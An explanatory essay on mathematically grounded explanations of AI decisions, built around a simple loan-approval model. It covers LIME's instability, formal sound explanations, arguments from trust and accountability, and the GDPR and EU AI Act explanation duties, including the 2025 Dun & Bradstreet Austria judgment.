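# Trust, accountability and transparency standards as reasons for mathematical explanation of AI systems

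## What is a mathematically grounded explanation of an AI decision?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to explain why an AI system produced a particular output, or how it behaves in general. Interest in it grew as lenders, hospitals and courts adopted models that learn from data and whose rules nobody wrote down. Most XAI methods produce something that looks like a reason, such as a ranking of the inputs or a highlighted patch of an image. A mathematically grounded explanation meets a stricter standard, because someone can prove that it has a precisely stated property, or prove a limit on how far it falls short.

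### The model as a function

A trained model of any size is a function that takes an input and returns an output. The input is a list of features, such as a loan applicant's income and age. The output may be a class (approve or refuse) or a number (a probability of default). *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a classifier as a map from feature space, the set of all possible combinations of feature values, to a set of classes. Training selects one such map. The developer chooses a general form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and an algorithm tunes them until the outputs fit a set of past examples.

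Take a lender whose model has three yes-or-no features: steady income, a clean credit record, and a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't). The model is

approve = income AND (record OR guarantor)

The model approves three of the eight possible applicants: those with steady income and at least one of a clean record or a guarantor. It refuses an applicant with steady income, no clean record and no guarantor, which is the input (1, 0, 0).

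Anyone can read this model, but only because of its form. A neural network trained on the lender's past decisions could compute the same eight outputs through a few hundred weights, and the lender could publish every weight without the applicant learning anything. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that one can always print a network's weights and activations (its intermediate values). The printout is technically an explanation taken from the decision process itself, but nobody can understand it except for the most trivial problems. Disclosure helps when a model is a black box only because it is proprietary, but Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts functions too complicated for any human to comprehend as black boxes.

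### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), an international technical specification, acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency, links transparency to what happened in a system, explainability to how the system reached a decision, and interpretability to why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. These distinctions are neat but hard to apply. For the loan model, for example, the answers to "how" and "why" both come from the same formula.

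Transparency is the availability of information about a system's data, design, use and workings. Publishing a model's few hundred weights is a form of transparency. Interpretability, as Rudin uses the word, is a property of a model whose designer has restricted its form so that people can follow it. An explanation is an account, given to a particular audience, of why a system produced an output or how it behaves in general. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) formally defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and some purpose. The list of weights may be enough for an engineer with a debugger, but it does not explain the decision to the applicant.

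An explanation can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the whole model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that predicts which critical-care patients will die. A global method gives age a single importance score for the whole model, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient.

A developer can make an AI decision explainable in two ways. One is to build a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. The other is to train whichever model performs best and produce an explanation afterwards, called a post hoc explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposes, as a strict test of readability, that a person should be able to work through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. Even a linear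 model fails this test if it has thousands of features, and so does a decision tree if it is deep enough.

Post hoc explanations have a different weakness. They can lack faithfulness, meaning that they don't match what the model computes. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Suppose it uses age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data she discusses, so a second model built to explain the first could reproduce most of its predictions from race alone. The resulting explanation, that the original model's predictions are based on race, would be false.

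### Several correct answers to "why?"

Suppose the refused applicant asks for the reason. The lender could reply with any of these:

- She has neither a clean record nor a guarantor.
- She has no guarantor, and with one the model would have approved her.
- She has no clean record, and with one the model would have approved her.
- The model approves only people with steady income and either a clean record or a guarantor, and she isn't one of them.

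All four are true, but they aren't interchangeable. Lacking a guarantor isn't enough for a refusal, since the model approves people without one if they have steady income and a clean record. Lacking both a guarantor and a clean record is enough. The full rule covers everybody, but the applicant has to work out how it applies to her, and a large network has no rule that short. Her steady income counted in her favour but didn't prevent the refusal, and it isn't obvious whether an explanation should mention it.

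Sheh and Monteath observe that infinitely many explanations fit a single decision, just as infinitely many functions pass through a single data point, and that only one of them matches the underlying process. In the loan case, there is still more than one answer even though the whole process is visible, because "why?" can mean different things. The applicant may be asking what was sufficient for the refusal, what would have reversed it, or how much each feature contributed.

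### What the mathematics adds

Stating a property fixes the question, and then one can check whether an explanation answers it. Four kinds of property recur in the research:

- Axioms: the researcher writes down rules that any division of credit among the features should obey and uses the scoring method that satisfies them, as with Shapley values, which come from game theory.
- Logical guarantees: a proof shows that certain feature values force the output whatever the other features are, and a minimal set of such features is an abductive explanation.
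- Optimisation: a search looks for the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different output, which gives a counterfactual explanation.
- Error bounds: a proof caps how far a simple stand-in model can depart from the original.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses the name "formal explainable AI" for the study of explanations with provable guarantees. Much of that work concerns logical guarantees.

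An explanation can be exactly true of a model without reproducing it. For example, "The model refuses everyone who has neither a clean record nor a guarantor" is exactly true of the loan model, though it describes only part of the model's behaviour. Rudin writes, "Explanations must be wrong," arguing that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and then nobody would need the original. Her argument applies to an explanation that is a second model meant to imitate the first, but not to a statement about the model. Chagas, Viana and colleagues (2026) applied logical explanations to a model of cardiac risk and reported 100% fidelity in *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy*. That figure is almost guaranteed if the encoding and the solver are correct, because the method keeps only explanations that pass the proof.

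Her objection is stronger against imitation models. She notes that an explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader who can't tell which explanations are wrong has little reason to trust any of them. An average agreement rate is also weaker than a true error bound, which limits the discrepancy on every input it covers.

A proof can still establish the wrong property. Haufe and colleagues regard the usual axioms as meaningful sanity checks that do not show whether an explanation is correct or useful for its purpose. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may use age to correct the reading. An explanation that lists age then describes the model accurately, but it could mislead a doctor into concluding that age is related to the disease.

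Most explainability research doesn't get as far as these problems. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. These figures are rough, because the model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they also surveyed, 53% had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% cited rigorous research behind it.

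### LIME, a method without a guarantee

A method needs more than equations to be grounded in this sense. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) has plenty of equations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, and more than 21,000 papers had cited that paper by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

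The idea is that a complicated function may look nearly straight from close up. LIME takes the input x and makes many altered copies z, keeping some features and replacing others. It runs the model f on every copy. Each copy gets a weight that shrinks with its distance D from x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The kernel width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. LIME then fits a linear model g by minimising the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies, and reports the coefficients of g. The result is a feature attribution, a number for each input feature that is meant to show its contribution to the output.

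This method finds the best linear fit but puts no limit on how bad that fit can be. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this form where the model is highly non-linear even close to x. They suggest estimating how good the fit is on the samples and showing users the estimate.

On the loan model one can skip the sampling and use all eight possible applicants as the copies. With approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the refused applicant gets these explanations:

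| Kernel width σ | Income | Record | Guarantor | Value of g for the applicant (model's output: 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| very large | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row. Her income hardly matters with a narrow kernel, but with a very wide one it matters three times as much as either of the other features. In the last row g puts her exactly halfway between refusal and approval, although the model refuses her outright. Each row fairly describes some neighbourhood, but LIME provides no standard for choosing the right one. Haufe and colleagues object more generally that Ribeiro and colleagues never define which features would be correct to highlight, so a feature counts as important because the algorithm highlights it.

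*Regional Explanations* (2026) describes LIME's kernel width as hard to tune, particularly when there are many features. Two runs of ordinary LIME on the same decision can also give different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) traces this fault, the method's best known, to the random sampling of altered copies of the input.

Two older studies measured the errors. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) found that in about 20% of explanations, LIME's linear score differed from the original model's probability by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) used exact reasoning on five datasets to check whether the features LIME picked were enough to force the output, with no unnecessary features included. On lending data, 75.6% of the explanations passed. On a German credit dataset, 0.1% did,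 and 85.3% named features that weren't enough, so another person could match the explanation and get the opposite result. The test is harsh, since LIME isn't guaranteed to pick sufficient features. But someone who hears "refused because of your record" will probably take their record as a sufficient reason.

LIME can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. A developer can check such a hint against the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The refused applicant usually has neither the lender's data nor its model, so she cannot check a hint herself.

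## Why are trust and accountability thought to require explanation?

People who want AI decisions explained usually argue either that the public should be able to trust the systems that affect it or that organisations using those systems should answer for the results. Neither claim is about explanation, so each needs further premises to support a duty to explain, and still more to support a duty to explain with mathematical guarantees. Policy documents tend to omit these premises. Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, complain that people who list criteria for "trustworthy AI", such as fairness, accountability and transparency, haven't explained why a system that meets them deserves trust.

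### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, and it can be mistaken, as it was when professional investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which is a fact about the person or institution. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. The poll measured attitudes and is not evidence of who tells the truth. Trust benefits the person who gives it only if it is well placed, so increasing trust is not by itself a good reason to provide explanations.

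Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) turn this distinction into a definition in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. A contract, in their terms, is a specific thing that a person relies on a model to do, such as "predict defaults accurately" or "don't discriminate by race". A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if she believes it is trustworthy and accepts that she will be worse off if it isn't. Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it.

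The causal condition suggests measuring someone's trust before and after making the model worse or better. Suppose a loan officer trusts a scoring model because its screens look professional. His trust wouldn't change if the lender put a much worse model behind the same screens, so it is unwarranted, even if the current model is excellent. The condition doesn't settle how much trust is warranted, as Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. Someone can respond to a model's reliability and still trust it too much, so fully warranted trust also has to match the reliability.

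With these definitions the argument from trust looks like this:

1. People should rely on an AI system for important decisions only if their trust in it is warranted.
2. Trust is warranted only if the system's actual reliability causes it and sets its level.
3. If people can't read the model, only an explanation can connect their trust to its reliability.
4. So AI systems that people rely on for important decisions need explanations.

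The third premise is weak, and Jacovi and colleagues describe a way around it. You might trust a doctor because she cites respectable studies for her diagnosis, which they call intrinsic trust, or because she has a long history of correct diagnoses, which they call extrinsic trust. Explanations serve intrinsic trust, but only if the user understands the model's true reasoning and already has some idea of what good reasoning on the task looks like. A layperson may follow every step of a small decision tree for a specialist medical problem and still not know whether the steps are sensible.

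### What an explanation adds to a good track record

The view that a track record is enough is most common in medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that where doctors' knowledge of causes is incomplete, verified accuracy can matter more than an explanation of how a result was reached. Doctors already work this way. For example, they prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Durán and Jongsma, whose view Ferrario and Loi discuss, hold that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's output because a reliable process produced it.

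Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, extend the argument to regulation. They want validation to become a central requirement, with checks before and after release and independent third-party evaluators. Validation here means testing whether outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They expect this to be cheaper than explanation for complex models. They warn that a poor explanation can be worse than none, because it may raise people's confidence in a wrong recommendation.

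I think this argument is right about much and defeats the third premise as stated. But a track record supports trust only in the contract that somebody tested. Jacovi and colleagues say this requires that the test data represent the real cases, that the world not change much between testing and use, and that the metric capture the contract.

 

Lending breaks these conditions in a way that medicine often doesn't. How a patient fares later often shows whether the diagnosis was right. A lender can count how many of its approved borrowers default, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its track record therefore leaves out mistaken refusals, which are the errors that concern a refused applicant.

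A test can also miss a model's fault when the test data has the same flaw as the training data. The held-out posts used to test Ribeiro and colleagues' atheism classifier contained the same giveaway words as its training data, so its high accuracy did not reveal the problem.

Jacovi and colleagues use a different example to show what explanation can add. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and the model is right about 80% of the salaried applicants and 20% of the self-employed ones. Overall it is right half the time, no better than chance. A loan officer who knows this pattern can anticipate when the model will be right and rely on it for salaried applicants, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. But the lender could also find the pattern without an explanation, by splitting its test results by type of employment, which weakens the example as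 an argument for explanation. An explanation is most useful when nobody has thought to make that split.

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanation does much for the user's trust even then. They define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI system about a skin lesion but hesitates to overrule it, because it is more accurate on average than doctors of his experience. An explanation method then highlights the pixels that contributed most to the prediction, and they lie far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. The explanation has made him monitor the system more closely, which by their definition means he trusts it less. But the doctor and the system may be more reliable as a pair, and the patient relies on the pair. Patients then have reason to trust the AI partly because doctors don't trust it completely.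 Whether doctors actually catch errors this way is a question for experiments.

Another defence of explanation appeals to clinicians' preferences. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems, since an accurate system does no good if nobody uses it. But this argument is about trust rather than trustworthiness, and it would apply equally if the clinicians' preference were a mistake.

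Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel concede that validation mustn't become an excuse for opacity. Their example, which concerns accountability more than trust, is a credit-scoring system that penalises certain demographic groups because of biased data. Without an explanation, the people affected can't identify or challenge the source of the bias.

### The lender has to answer to somebody

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, traces the idea of accountability to bookkeeping under William I of England, who in 1085 required property holders to give a count of what they owned. Today it is mostly the authorities who have to account to the public. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor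 may face consequences. Someone other than the forum can impose those consequences. For example, an ombudsman often cannot punish an actor but can prompt others who can.

Transparency alone doesn't meet this definition. If the lender publishes its formula, anyone can read it, but nobody has to examine it and the lender doesn't have to answer questions. Bovens regards openness as a very important precondition of accountability because it can give a forum information.

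The actor in the loan case is the lender. The model can't justify anything or suffer a penalty. So the argument from accountability runs:

1. An accountable lender must explain and justify its conduct to a forum.
2. When the lender acts on a model's output, the resulting refusal is the lender's conduct.
3. The lender can't explain or justify a refusal without knowing why the model produced it.
4. So the lender needs an explanation of the model's output.

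This is a stronger argument than the one from trust, because giving reasons is part of what accountability means. The third premise is still too general, since different people ask the lender for different things. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) make this point central to their definition of transparency in *Transparency as Answerability*. A system is transparent to someone to the degree that its structure can provide answers to that person's legitimate questions. They developed the idea while assessing a recruitment tool for a Swedish municipality, where a candidate might ask why she was rejected, a recruiter might ask how the scores were produced, and an auditor might ask whether all candidates were treated equally.

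Suppose the refused applicant's credit record is in fact clean, and a credit bureau has put somebody else's default on her file. The model received (1, 0, 0) when the true input was (1, 1, 0), which it would have approved. The model worked perfectly and the refusal was still wrong. Four people now need something from the lender:

| Who asks | Question | What would answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The applicant, to contest | Which fact should I dispute? | "You have neither a clean record nor a guarantor" |
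| The loan officer, to intervene | Should I override this refusal? | The same reason, before the refusal goes out |
| The auditor, to test | Does the model apply the lender's policy to everyone? | The outputs for all eight possible applicants |
| The court, to assign liability | Whose mistake caused the refusal? | A log of the inputs, their origin and the model's version |

Only the applicant and the loan officer need an explanation of this output. The auditor needs permission to run the model, and the court mainly needs records. The court's task is "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", in the words of the political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*. An explanation of the model wouldn't show that the false entry came from the bureau.

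As a model uses more features, testing every possible applicant quickly becomes impractical for an auditor. Thirty yes-or-no features already allow more than a billion applicants. A sample can miss a group that the model mistreats. A proof about every possible input would also cover the applicants left out of the sample, which is one of the better reasons for wanting mathematics here.

The applicant's need is the most contested. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) says that a person can contest a decision when she can examine the reasoning behind it, find a specific point of disagreement and challenge the decision on that basis. He argues that post hoc methods such as LIME can't support this, because a person who disputes a LIME explanation is disputing an approximation of the model. This objection doesn't apply to every post hoc explanation, since a statement proved true of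 the model is also produced after the fact, but it does apply to an approximation whose error nobody knows. If the lender's explanation wrongly gave her income as the reason, the applicant would send in payslips and never look at her credit file.

### When explanation becomes the applicant's job

Even a correct explanation can leave the work of challenging a decision to the person with the fewest resources. The legal scholars Edwards and Veale made this objection to a right to explanation in 2017. They argued that the individual has to understand the explanation, notice the error and pursue the complaint, while the organisation meets its obligation by sending a letter. Leonelli also observes that the people most exposed to opaque decisions are often the least equipped to contest them. O'Neill found the same problem in medicine, where doctors and researchers give patients very complex consent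 forms based on false assumptions about how much people can take in.

She also notes that polls showed public trust declining over two or three decades in which accountability grew stronger. This counts against the assumption that more disclosure will automatically produce more trust, but it doesn't show that accountability reduces trust. The decline in trust may instead have led to the stronger accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites research in which distrust of government leads to more accountability obligations.

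One response is to give explanations to auditors and supervisors as well. An auditor who finds that a model mishandles a certain kind of record can help thousands of people who never complained. The available remedies are another reason to do this. Cranefield and Oren describe four: correcting the error, compensating the person, sanctioning those responsible and guaranteeing that the failure won't recur. The applicant might win the first two by herself, but she can hardly redesign the lender's procedures. She still needs an explanation, though, because she may be the only person who knows that the default on her file isn't hers.

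### Justification instead of explanation

Another objection, made by Górski (2026) in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, is that a loan applicant should get a justification rather than an explanation of the model. The justification would give the facts of her case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, joined by an argument that she and a supervisor can follow. Górski compares the lender with a judge. Nobody expects a judgment to describe which neurons fired in the judge's brain, and he thinks technical explanations often offer something similar.

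He is right that an explanation of the model is not enough. "You have neither a clean record nor a guarantor" is a sufficient reason for the refusal, but it doesn't show that the lender's rule is reasonable. To show that, the lender would need evidence, perhaps that borrowers with neither default far more often, and an argument that the rule is lawful and fair. The computer scientist William Swartout, whom London quotes, similarly used "justification" to mean an account of why a system's actions are reasonable given the principles of its domain.

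A justification can be sensible and have nothing to do with how the decision was made. Suppose a lender's model refuses people from certain postcodes. The lender could write a persuasive letter about the applicant's credit record instead. Every sentence in it might be true, and the policy it describes might be fair, but an applicant with the same record in another postcode would have got the loan. A justification therefore has to include a faithful explanation of the decision, or it hides the real reason. Judges can rationalise too, but their written reasons are useful partly because others can compare them with later cases and ask why the same reasons led to a different result.

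### From reasons to guarantees

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, begin their case for mathematics with such a comparison. In their story, a bank's AI declines Clive's loan application because he is aged 30 to 45 and earns between 50,000 and 70,000. His friend Bessie is baffled, because the same bank approved her application for the same reasons, and Clive sues. They report that earlier studies found situations like this with a frequency of up to 99.7% for some datasets and models, though that is the worst result, not a typical one.

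The lender could cause the same confusion by telling the refused applicant "you have no guarantor", which is also true of some people the model approves. "You have neither a clean record nor a guarantor" is true only of people it refuses. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call an explanation sound when it guarantees the output in this way. They argue that high-risk uses require trustworthy AI, which in turn requires explanations that are guaranteed to be sound, and that the best-known methods don't provide this guarantee.

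They also want explanations without unnecessary parts, and they criticise readable models for including them too. Suppose the lender writes its rule as a decision tree that checks for a guarantor first. Someone with a guarantor but no steady income follows the path "guarantor: yes; income: no; refuse". The path includes the guarantor, although lack of income is enough for refusal. In the experiments they cite, such redundancy often affected more than 80% of the paths in a tree.

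The argument works well for contesting a decision. An applicant can't do much with a reason that would equally have supported approval, and a sound reason commits the lender to treating everyone else who matches it the same way. This supports requiring a stated property that others can check. Certainty is the strictest version of that, but the argument doesn't show that every high-risk explanation needs a proof. A reason that holds for 99 out of 100 matching applicants might satisfy a supervisor, provided that somebody has established the figure and the lender discloses it.

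Soundness also depends only on the explanation and the model. In the credit bureau example, the sound explanation repeats the false entry. The lender that discriminates by postcode could soundly explain a refusal with "you live in this postcode". A proof of soundness would usefully expose the practice, but it wouldn't make the refusal more acceptable.

### Does everything depend on transparency?

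Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024), in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, take a different route from social demands to mathematics. They start from three definitions:

- Algorithmic transparency requires that the factors determining an algorithm-based decision be visible to the legislator, the operator, the user and other affected people.
- Algorithmic accountability concerns which party, individual or possibly system should answer for harm or losses from such decisions, particularly faulty ones.
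- The right to explanation entitles an affected individual to know all the relevant factors and the specific form they took in her case.

They treat the right to explanation as a direct application of transparency and hold that accountability is impossible without the understanding that transparency provides. They therefore choose transparency as the requirement to translate into mathematics, where it becomes a condition on what a given type of computer can compute with guaranteed correctness.

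The first dependence holds largely because Boche and colleagues define the right so broadly. If the applicant is entitled to know every relevant factor, every factor must be visible, at least to her. A narrower right would require less to be visible. The sound explanation "neither a clean record nor a guarantor" leaves out her steady income, which is a relevant factor in the model. It would satisfy Marques-Silva and Ignatiev but fall short of the broader right. Researchers who agree that explanations need mathematical guarantees can therefore disagree about what the guarantees should cover.

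The narrowest kind of accountability does not require explanation. A legislature could make lenders compensate everyone they wrongly refuse, whatever the cause. A court would then have to establish that the refusal was wrong, but not which factors produced it. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel recommend this sort of strict liability partly because it encourages thorough testing even where no explanation is available. Explanation is more plausibly required when a court has to divide the blame between the lender, the developer and the credit bureau, or when accountability includes the duty to justify that Bovens describes. Even then, the court or other forum needs to know only the factors relevant to its question, which may be far fewer than all of them.

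Boche and colleagues accept that AI could prevail without meeting their condition, by producing better results on average than people do. Driverless cars, for example, might win acceptance by improving accident statistics. They thought liability problems after accidents might ultimately prevent this, but driverless taxis already carry paying passengers. Boche and colleagues also say that human intelligence, if regarded as an algorithm, presumably wouldn't fully meet the condition either.

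## What explanation does the law require?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is at the centre of most legal arguments about explaining automated decisions. It binds any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which the regulation terms a controller. A lender that scores applicants is one. Three provisions matter here:

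- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. A controller may still make such decisions where a contract makes them necessary, where a law authorises them or where the person explicitly consents. If the controller relies on contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.
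- Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.
- Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and its list of safeguards includes a right to "an explanation of the decision reached".

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a right by itself.

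### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the regulation would in effect create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They pointed out that the three safeguards listed in Article 22 don't include explanation. The European Parliament had wanted it in the binding text, but the negotiators left it only in the recital. Wachter and her colleagues read Article 15 as a duty to describe how a system works in general, not to explain a decision it has already produced.

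Later in 2017, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for instance to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining the system can be separated so neatly from explaining the decision. The loan model from the first section supports this doubt. Anyone who knows the rule, and knows that the applicant has steady income but neither a clean record nor a guarantor, can work out why the model refused her. The argument is weaker for a large neural network, because a general description short enough to read may not determine any single output.

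Another gap arose when lenders bought credit scores from an agency, as they often do. The agency could claim that it had only calculated a number and that the lender made the decision, while the lender could claim not to know how the agency had calculated it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender's choice depends heavily on the score. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian government, say the ruling markedly sharpened Article 22.

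### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The case that largely settled the dispute began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. The operator had relied on an automated assessment of her credit by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the score came about. The decision became final, but the company gave her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible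 for enforcement, nevertheless found that the company had done its duty.

CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to establish what the company had to hand over. The expert asked for:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value
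- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

The Vienna court also found clear signs that the company's information was false. The information CK had received, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but the actual profiling had treated her as not creditworthy, even for €10 a month. The court reasoned that the right of access would be useless if controllers could answer with incorrect information. It referred the case to the Court of Justice, which answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won her first judgment.

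### What the Court of Justice decided

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers both how the mechanism works and the result of the decision (paragraph 57), so it includes the individual explanation that Wachter and her colleagues thought was missing. The Court relied mainly on the purpose of the article, reasoning that people can't effectively express a view on a decision, or contest it, if they don't understand the reasons for it. It used Recital 71 to support this reading, but found the right in the article itself.

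The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. The Court held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). The complexity of a system doesn't relieve the controller of its duty to explain (paragraph 61).

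For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find a simpler explanation sufficient, one telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62). Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. The Court left the finding to the national court and offered counterfactuals as one possibility among others.

Suppose the lender using the loan model tells the refused applicant, "With a guarantor, you would have been approved." That is true and easy to understand, and it fits paragraph 62. But the applicant must also be able to understand which of her personal data the lender used, and the lender's statement doesn't reveal that the model used her income or credit record. It also leaves out the other change that would have reversed the refusal, a clean credit record. The judgment contains no rule for how many such changes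 a controller must report, or which to choose when there are thousands. A careful lender would probably list the data it used and mention both changes.

The Court objected to complex formulas, so the lender's whole formula might pass if the lender put it into words, but the weights of a neural network that computes the same outputs would not.

LIME's scores are harder to defend, because they changed greatly for the same refusal when the width of the neighbourhood changed. It is hard to see how all of them could describe the principles actually applied. But the Court didn't consider feature attributions, and a lender could argue that a well-tested approximation is good enough.

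Mathematics can test a claim of "equal weighting". Suppose the lender said that it gave its three features equal weight in a points total and approved everyone above some mark. An applicant with a clean record and a guarantor but no steady income would then have the same total as one with a clean record and steady income but no guarantor. The model refuses the first applicant and approves the second, so the claim must be false whatever the pass mark.

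### Trade secrets and the problem of checking

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state can't fix the result in advance. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about other people, must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see (paragraphs 74 to 76).

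This arrangement also lets someone other than the controller compare the explanation with the system. The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the applicant can verify its accuracy herself. The Court of Justice answered this together with the questions about content, and set no such condition. CK was entitled to a true account, including an explanation of why the actual profiling differed from the result she had received, but the Court didn't adopt the expert's demand for a year of comparison scores.

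So the GDPR requires explanations to be faithful but gives the applicant no dependable way to test whether they are. CK could see that something was wrong only because a very good score didn't fit with a refusal. Most false explanations won't contradict the outcome so plainly. A data protection authority can demand all the information it needs for an investigation, but somebody has to prompt it to investigate, and it still needs a technical way to check the answer.

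*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, states the duty a little more fully than paragraph 61 of the English judgment, adding that the person must be able to understand *how* the controller used her data, as well as which data it used. The release isn't binding, but the duty to explain "procedure and principles" supports the same reading.

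The European Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating these changes after the AI amendments had passed, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 13 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, requires the provider of a high-risk system, roughly the company that develops it, to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with complete, correct and clear instructions that state its accuracy and, "where applicable", its technical ability to supply information relevant to explaining an output. A provider whose system has no explanation tool could argue that the requirement to describe this ability doesn't apply, but it would still have the general duty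 to make outputs interpretable.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. A loan officer must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as an example of something to take into account, but it doesn't require a particular tool or set a standard for how accurately the tool must represent the model.

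Of the three articles, only Article 86 gives the applicant anything directly. Under the text reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, on the European Commission's website, an affected person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud.

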